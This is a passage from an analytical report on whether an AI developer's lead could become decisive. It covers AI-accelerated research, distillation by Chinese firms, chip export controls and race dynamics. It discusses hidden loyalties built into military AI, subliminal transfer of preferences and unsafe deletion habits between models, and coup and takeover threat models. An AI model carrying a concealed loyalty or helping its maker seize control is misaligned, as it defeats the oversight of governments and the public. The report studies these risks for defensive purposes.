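| Form of check | Capability needed | Lead tolerated | Basis |
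|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement in routine work | Good enough for a fixed job | As long as AI has done the job acceptably, often a year or more | Reasoning; the year is a judgement |
| Replacement in the newest work | Close to the frontier in that field | Perhaps two months or less | Judgement from one benchmark |
| Defence of a well-prepared network | Finds and repairs nearly all the flaws the leader could exploit | Perhaps six months | Judgement; small experiments with mixed results |
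| Detection from complete records | Understands the records and raises few enough alarms for people to check | At least five months | One case, with an attacker that meant no harm |
| Detection of secret loyalties | Unknown, perhaps close to the leader's level | Unknown | No direct evidence |
| Opposition that delays or deters | Some forces survive the first attack and can still act | Perhaps six months, if the forces share no flaw | Judgement; the coup research covers only human forces |
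| Opposition that defeats the leader | Similar effectiveness, or many more machines that can fight at once | Perhaps three months | Judgement from simple models of combat |

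## Could a lead of months become too large to close?

A counterweight can tolerate a lead of three or six months only if AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader will make more progress each month, and a follower six months behind will face a much stronger opponent.

### How the gap grows

Companies improve their models partly by buying more chips and partly by finding better algorithms and training data. Researchers find these by thinking of ideas, writing code and running experiments. A good enough model can do some of that work, so the company that has it gets more research done and builds its next model sooner. That next model can do a larger share of the work. The leader benefits first because it is the first to have a good enough model.

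Suppose research runs s times faster once a company's models pass some threshold of ability, and the follower passes it L months after the leader. In those L months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in s × L months. So:

gap when the follower reaches the threshold = s × L months of progress at the old pace

The table shows progress from the threshold, measured in months at the old pace, when s is 4 and L is 6.

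| Months since the leader passed the threshold | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap | Backward-looking lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 6 |

The follower always reaches each level six months after the leader, but the gap in capability quadruples, from six months of progress at the recent pace to 24. On CAISI's scale, six months of progress recently multiplied the odds of solving a task by about 7.3, so 24 months would multiply them by 7.3 to the fourth power, or about 2,800. The leader would then solve nearly three quarters of the tasks that the follower solves one time in a thousand.

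By the same arithmetic, faster research would reduce how far behind a follower could be and still serve as a counterweight. If research ran at four times the 2026 pace, a maximum lag of six months today would become six weeks, and one of three months would become about three weeks.

In this example, the gap stops growing at 24 months because research speeds up only once. If each company's pace instead doubled when it passed the threshold and again every six months, the lag would stay at six months but the gap would keep growing. It would be 12 months when the follower passed the threshold, 24 months half a year later and 48 months after a full year.

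The follower does better if it can buy the leader's model and use it for research. If the leader keeps the model to itself for H months before selling it, and H is less than L, then:

gap = L + (s − 1) × H

With a two-month hold, the gap grows from 6 months to 12 instead of 24. Once both companies are working at the new pace, the lag falls to 3 months. But customers may not get the full benefit, because the leader can refuse to help them with AI research and can run its models on far more chips. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as ordinary users have.

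### Decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world. He called a lead large enough for this a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depended on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought the leader would probably finish before any rival began if the takeoff lasted hours or days, but that several projects would probably go through it together if it lasted decades. He thought a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

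Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort put into improving the AI divided by how hard the AI is to improve. Effort rises steeply once the AI supplies most of it, so the takeoff can accelerate even if each improvement is harder than the last. A follower's prospects depend on how its lag compares with the length of the takeoff. A six-month lag is harmless in a 20-year takeoff but probably too large to close in a two-week one. Today's lags are weeks or months, and in many current forecasts the takeoff lasts about a year, so the world is in Bostrom's middle case, where the outcome is uncertain.

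A long lead does not have to be decisive. The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, but it had few bombs at first and did not use those months to stop the Soviet programme.

Forethought has since studied which kinds of acceleration would favor a single leader. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish explosions in which AI improves only software, those in which it also improves chip technology, and those in which it improves the whole industry, including the factories. They expect a software-only explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs no new chips. An industry-wide explosion would spread power over many countries and industries, because the leader would depend on their factories and suppliers.

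### Forethought's model

The main objection to a software explosion is that good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from data on past research that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this. The key quantity is r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more or faster AI researchers on the same chips. In a simple version of the model, where research effort grows in proportion to efficiency:

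time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, then take ten months if r is 2, two and a half years if r is 1, and more than 13 years if r is 0.7. A forecast with a modest error in r could therefore predict a sudden explosion when the improvement would be gradual.

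Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added three more parameters. The first is the initial jump in the pace of software progress when a company automates its research. The second is the distance to the physical limits of software. Without those limits, an r above 1 would imply infinite progress in a finite time. The third is how much effort is wasted when many AI researchers work in parallel, since a thousand copies get less than a thousand times as much done as one. Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with different values to see how often each outcome occurred.

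Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measure these years at the recent rate of progress from chips and software together, and any growth in the supply of chips would add to the total. If the pace were steady during such a year, a follower six months behind would trail by more than 18 months of progress at the recent rate in the first case and more than five years in the second.

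Their 20% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. When a reader objected that they were too confident about the limits of software, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than their range, which would make very large explosions more likely.

### Evidence from 2026

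METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal results, including the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 18 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

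Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep other developers from learning from it. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could attribute everything to one jump, when the company introduced its Mythos models. The internal models' scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's chart found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63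 times the earlier pace also fitted the points quite well. A faster pace would make each month of lag a larger gap in capability, whereas a jump alone would give the leader a one-time advantage.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). According to METR's *Review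 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

AI-driven acceleration has begun, but there is little public sign so far that it favors one developer. If Anthropic had started level with its rivals in October 2025, and only Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times the old pace, it would have been about 11 months of old-pace progress ahead a year later. But in November 2026 OpenAI and Google released models within four points of Anthropic's best on Artificial Analysis' index, and Moonshot's lag on Epoch's index had shrunk between November 2025 and July 2026. It seems much more likely that the rivals have sped up too than that Anthropic is holding back models far better than those it sells.

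A constant lag becomes more dangerous when progress speeds up, even if it speeds up equally for everyone. At 1.9 times the old pace, a follower three months behind is missing progress that would previously have taken almost six months.

### Chips, experiments and harder problems

To double the overall pace of progress, researchers must get far more than twice as much done. Cotra explains that progress also depends on training compute, whose growth has not sped up, so algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get about six to nine times as much done.

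Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so AI has to keep helping more just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase in labour, as though each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

By the same reasoning, quadrupling the pace of progress without more chips would require algorithms to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast, because Cotra's figures imply that algorithms account for between half and two thirds of ordinary progress. Researchers would have to get about 30 to 49 times as much done. That is roughly five times as much as doubling the pace would require, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

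Economists sometimes make a stronger objection, that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's recent progress rules this out, because labour grew much faster than compute and research still sped up. But he thinks a shortage of chips could plausibly hold research back later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case progress would have to wait for the chips to train them. Davidson thinks an explosion is far from inevitable and the evidence for it is not overwhelming. Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

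Training a large model takes months, and experiments use expensive chips. Eth and Davidson suggest that these obstacles will shrink as research advances if better algorithms keep making both training and experiments more efficient, as they have historically.

A follower with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so it may speed up less than the leader did at the same level of ability. Suppose the follower in the table reached only twice the old pace after it passed the threshold, while the leader continued at four times that pace. Twelve months later, the gap would have grown from 24 months of old-pace progress to 48, and the lag from six months to twelve. This is the most dangerous case for a counterweight because the follower would fall further behind by every measure.

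### Research that nobody can check quickly

Most of the measured acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming by having a computer check millions of attempts. It is harder to train a model this way to choose research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Even perfect code will not speed up research for long if the AI writes it for poorly chosen experiments.

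*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, tested models on both verifiable tasks and tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the length of task models can complete is still growing exponentially on some kinds of work. Models did worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

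If task length keeps doubling every four months, its growth is exponential but the pace is steady. Only a shorter doubling time would show that progress was speeding up. METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the task lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

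Data from inside the companies suggests that models can do less than benchmarks indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such predictions imply. This is strong evidence against inferring task lengths from benchmark scores, but weaker evidence against acceleration, because a model that handles only short tasks could still save researchers a great deal of time if they gave it thousands of them.

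Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. METR reached a similar but more cautious conclusion at Anthropic, where AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers see early signs that it soon might. If it does, this objection to a software explosion will be much weaker.

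### Leaks

Ideas have usually spread quickly between AI companies. Researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and competitors learn from successful products which approaches work. DeepSeek took only 4.3 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model on several benchmarks. If all of a leader's discoveries reached its rivals within weeks, it would struggle to build a lasting lead.

Leaks limit how many months a follower trails the leader, but the progress made in those months depends on the speed of research. If a follower can copy each discovery d months after the leader makes it, and research runs at s times its old pace, the follower is s × d months of old-pace progress behind. With a delay of 4.3 months and research at four times the old pace, that gap is more than 17 months. To keep the gap constant as research speeds up, discoveries would have to leak sooner.

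AI could speed up or slow down the spread of secrets to rivals. Automation may leave fewer employees who know the secrets and could take them to a competitor. Anthropic's redactions show that it already treats details of its acceleration as valuable to rivals. But Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that can replace human researchers, and maybe the model itself. A stolen model would close the gap at once, though a thief with few chips would soon fall behind again. A small domestic developer that obeys the law could not catch up this way, so theft might keep China as a rival to the leader without providing a counterweight in the leader's own country.

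### From software to power

A lead in software has to change something outside the computer before it gives anyone control of a country. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. In their example from medicine, AI might find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They treat such delays as a problem to work on rather than a permanent limit, so their argument does not imply that turning a software lead into control will always be slow.

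Weapons face similar delays. An army has to test a new drone, a factory has to buy machine tools and parts, and soldiers have to learn to use the drone. Suppose each side needs two years to field each new generation of drones, however good the AI that designs them, and the follower fields each one six months after the leader. The follower is then one generation behind for six months in every 24 and level for the other 18. Faster research does not change this unless it also speeds up testing and production.

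This protection is uneven. An attack on computer networks needs no factory, and a developer can send a software update to drones already in service within hours. AI could also bypass a slow procedure, for example by testing designs in simulation. The plots that worry Forethought most, such as building a hidden loyalty into military AI, use weapons the state has already built. The slow conversion of software into industry therefore protects less against a leader that already supplies the state's army than against one that has to build its own.

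Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But his framework leaves open what would happen after the kind of break that makes a lead grow, so it cannot by itself rule out a decisive advantage.

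### What would settle the question

Researchers disagree much more about s than about L. The table shows the gap that a six-month lag would produce at different speeds. Epoch's frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and the last column uses that rate. The speeds from Davidson and Houlden apply only if a software explosion happens and keeps a steady pace during those six months.

| Speed | Basis | Gap in months at the old pace | Gap in Epoch points |
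|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR, including other developers' models | 8 | 10 |
| 1.9 | METR, Anthropic's models | 11 | 13 |
| 2 to 3 | Davidson, full automation without an explosion | 12 to 18 | 14 to 21 |
| More than 3 | Davidson and Houlden, about 60% likely | More than 18 | More than 21 |
| More than 10 | Davidson and Houlden, about 20% likely | More than 60 | More than 70 |

Whether the gap levels off depends mostly on r and on the supply of chips for experiments. The benefit could go to one company or to several, depending on how soon rivals can use AI of similar quality for their own research. That timing is easier to observe, and the figures for November 2026 are reassuring about the three leading American companies.

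If the trailing developer stayed the same number of months behind the leader but the gap between their scores widened, that would be an early sign that the lead was starting to compound. Moonshot's releases up to July 2026 showed no such trend on Epoch's index. Evaluators would need hard tests to detect such a trend, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

A longer delay between internal use and release would be another warning sign. In dprkay's reading of METR's chart, two internal models scored about 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, or roughly three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace. If that gap grew to several months, the public rankings would no longer show who was ahead or by how much.

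It would also matter if AI began to do well at open-ended research, for instance by designing tests that METR's staff wanted to use or writing papers that expert reviewers accepted. The leader might then move chips from paying customers to its own research, or stop selling its best research models, because each month of exclusive use would be worth more than the lost sales. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the study.

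## What keeps followers close, and what does that cost?

Followers have stayed within months of the leader with far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers have made up for much of that difference by some other means, and a government that relies on a follower needs to know whether those means would still work if the leader tried to block them.

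### Routes to catching up

The easiest way to catch up is to wait. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level, and cheaper chips reduce the cost further. How quickly the cost falls is disputed. The title of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a factor of 60 a year. One participant in that discussion found a factor of 16 to 26 reasonable for benchmark scores, but too high for real improvement in algorithms, and thought a factor of three too low. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing budget, it can afford the leader's current model after roughly:

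delay in years = ln 10 / ln(factor by which the cost falls each year)

The delay is about seven months if costs fall 60-fold a year, ten months if they fall 16-fold, and 25 months if they fall threefold. Most measured lags for Chinese models are between three and eight months. Falling costs alone would explain such short lags only at the fastest rate, so something else is probably also helping followers keep up.

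Followers stay close partly by using other people's ideas. Epoch AI's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the system's design came close to reproducing it within seven months, scoring about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Rivals can also learn which methods work from a released product, as they did from OpenAI's first reasoning model.

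Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and they also share them in conversation. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes Silicon Valley employees going home and discussing the latest technical secrets with friends. He thinks Chinese developers have an advantage here because they deliberately build on each other's published work.

Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth as many chips. The leader can copy too, especially from open-weight models, and it can hire the follower's best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower that learned every secret of a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

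### How much distillation contributes

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, but training on that text is still useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer explained that this appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then use it many times.

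In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from the models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide their identity. It calls distillation the core of their strategy.

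The advisory describes the scale of the copying but doesn't estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Some of its details suggest that copying played a smaller role. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out seven months before GPT-5, so GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions of V3. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented only 37 days after Fable 5's release. In that time, Moonshot could have used the data to improve the last phase of K3's training, but it could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

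China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation was common, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, without promising anything specific. An American official familiar with the talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data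 and model design.

Both governments have an interest in their answer. Epoch AI has less at stake, and its estimate is somewhere between theirs. It collected several pieces of evidence, which it describes as patchy:

- Developers of Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of their method, so a factor of six is an upper limit for its contribution.
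- OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.
- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%.

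Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can do as well as a developer that has about a third of them and doesn't use distillation. This is a large benefit, but the follower would still be behind the leader.

Other analysts mostly agree. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that distillation did not fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese developers had published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Lambert attributes a large part of the catching up to distillation but expects it to matter less, because models now learn many skills by trial and error in practice environments that a developer has to build itself.

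The best test of how much followers depend on distillation is what happens when the leader blocks it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. The report relies on an anonymous source, and Z.ai did not comment. If it is right, distillation matters enough to delay a flagship model, though Z.ai could still release a smaller one, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

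### A follower that depends on the leader

A follower that keeps up by copying is vulnerable because the leader can stop selling to it. This matters less in a crisis that lasts days, since the follower still has the model it has already trained, but the harm builds up over months. If a follower starts six months behind and progresses at half the leader's pace after losing access, it will be 12 months behind a year later. Someone planning to seize power could therefore cut off rivals a year in advance and describe it as protecting trade secrets.

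Copying also limits how far a follower can get. Epoch AI points out that only original research can take a developer past the frontier, while copying and distillation mainly help it catch up. The researchers in Shanghai warned that their own method could also leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

The leader can also interfere with the copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate steps, one of which is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers so that copying is less rewarding. Developers who do this deliberately give a rival worse training data, and the rival may not notice. The agencies want to protect American companies, but a leader with worse intentions could use the same technique to weaken its rivals' models in a particular subject, such as intrusion detection.

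A follower that trains on a leader's outputs may pick up the leader's faults, even if the leader is honest. This is a problem for any institution that uses one model to check the other. Suppose the leader's model misses a certain kind of security flaw 10% of the time and the follower's misses it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of the flaws get past both. If the follower has learned the leader's blind spots and misses everything the leader misses, 10% get past both, and the follower's check adds nothing. Weapons could have this problem too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

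### Traits that pass through training data

Some faults might pass from teacher to student without any visible sign in the data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the first model's favourite more often than it had before training.

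Subliminal learning would be alarming if it worked between rival companies' models, because nobody could find a secret loyalty by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues found it only when teacher and student started from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is necessary, because only similar networks connect the same hidden patterns with the same preferences. It also cites findings that shuffling the numbers or rewording the data destroys the signal.

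Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences transferred more weakly between models that had less in common. They trained many student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored a particular animal. A student passed their test if it ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than every comparison student, whose teacher had no such bias. The table shows the share of small models that passed, and the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal among those that did.

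| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting parameters, but it is far weaker and less reliable without them. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary filtered text. Text can carry more than numbers can, and it is what a distiller collects.

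Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap way to retrain a model by adding a small set of new parameters to the existing ones. In their experiments, the effect appeared only when they used LoRA with certain numbers of added parameters, and disappeared when they retrained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions given to the student. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in 13% when the test left them out, compared with 9% for the original model. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after retraining all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

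A teacher model's habits may pass to its students more easily than its tastes do. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained AI agents on the work of a teacher that tended to delete things. Students the same size as the teacher showed the habit in 35.5% of cases, up from 1.2% before, though individual training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. The rate rose by 13 to 15 percentage points when teacher and student differed in size. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), bad behaviour passed on even when the teacher only scored the student's own text.

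Distillation has mixed effects. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model stereotyped people more than ordinary models did and rarely admitted ignorance about recent events, but they leaked private information less.

None of these experiments tested loyalty to a person or a company. They suggest that hidden transfer is a small danger for a follower like Moonshot, which trains its own model from scratch and uses a rival's text in the later stages. The danger is larger for a supplier that starts from the leader's own open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trains it further on the outputs of a closely related model. A ministry choosing a second supplier should ask which model the supplier started from and whose outputs it used.

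### What would widen the gap

American policy is making it harder for Chinese followers to keep up. Chinese companies could not buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says a new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the chip restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of these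 chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent.

The threshold for "significant" is the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count together. Chan says large American data centres have hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so a Chinese developer that stayed below the limit would be renting far too little to compete at the frontier.

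Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. Its average lag would then grow even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every major model is four months behind at release, about as far as Kimi K3 was. With six months between releases, the lag reaches ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. With a year between releases, it reaches 16 months and averages ten. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the largest gap would grow from about 12 points to 19. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the gap, while weaker models caused by a chip shortage would increase it.

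A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a follower can serve. Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of presenting K3. An institution that turned to Moonshot in an emergency might have been unable to subscribe, though it could have run the model itself once Moonshot released the weights.

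The controls may have the opposite effect in the long run. Chan thinks they slow Chinese AI now but have pushed China into building its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese manufacturers had 41%. Their chips are still much weaker, and their factories can't make enough of them. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was less sure about what would happen after that.

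A weaker Moonshot changes little for the American government, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can still check one another. Newspapers, small states and courts that want a model nobody can switch off lose more, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Leaders can also widen the gap by offering their strongest models only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of distillation, because a follower can't copy outputs it never sees. The restriction also affects honest users, since an auditor or a rival's security team can't use the strongest model to look for flaws without the leader's approval.

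### Proposals to keep the gap small

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. A parliament's security staff, a military inspectorate and a court's technical experts could each have access to the leader's best model from the day the leader's own employees start using it, so the leader would no longer have exclusive use of it before release.

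The arrangement works only if the leader can't cut off access, as it could for an ordinary customer. Putting a copy of the model on the inspectors' own machines would solve that, but it would also create another copy that a spy could steal. The copy would also have any hidden loyalty that the original has. A shared model can therefore help a parliament defend its networks against outsiders, but another developer's model should check the shared model for loyalty to its maker.

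In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower proposal for cyber defence. It argues for "differential access", which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to cyber capabilities than everyone else. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely and restrict the most dangerous ones to a few vetted defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing worked much like this. With such access, Hugging Face could have used the leading commercial models to investigate its intrusion. Project Glasswing's weakness as a safeguard against the leader is that the leader chose the defenders. The leader would find it harder to exclude a public body with its own list of hospitals, power companies, courts and rival developers.

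Governments could also pay for computing power. In 2023 a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academic researchers access to chips and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Chan puts the planned spending of four American technology companies at $650 billion in 2026, about 1,500 times the task force's proposed annual budget. A public facility of that size could not train a rival to the leading models, but it could run open-weight models for auditors, test the leader's products and keep a replacement ready for essential services, all of which require much less computing power.

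### Objections

A close race may itself be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, and more care slows it down. The team with the highest value of capability minus care wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

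Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader takes care s, the follower can expect s(1 − e) by letting it win. To win instead, the follower must take slightly less care than s − d, which is then also its chance of success. Cutting corners pays if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), or in other words if s is greater than d/e. The most care the leader can take without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore:

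care = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader can maintain a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 83%. These numbers are only illustrative, but in this model a policy that helps the follower catch up makes everyone less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams can increase the danger, and that it rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This last finding counts against having evaluators publish the gap between developers.

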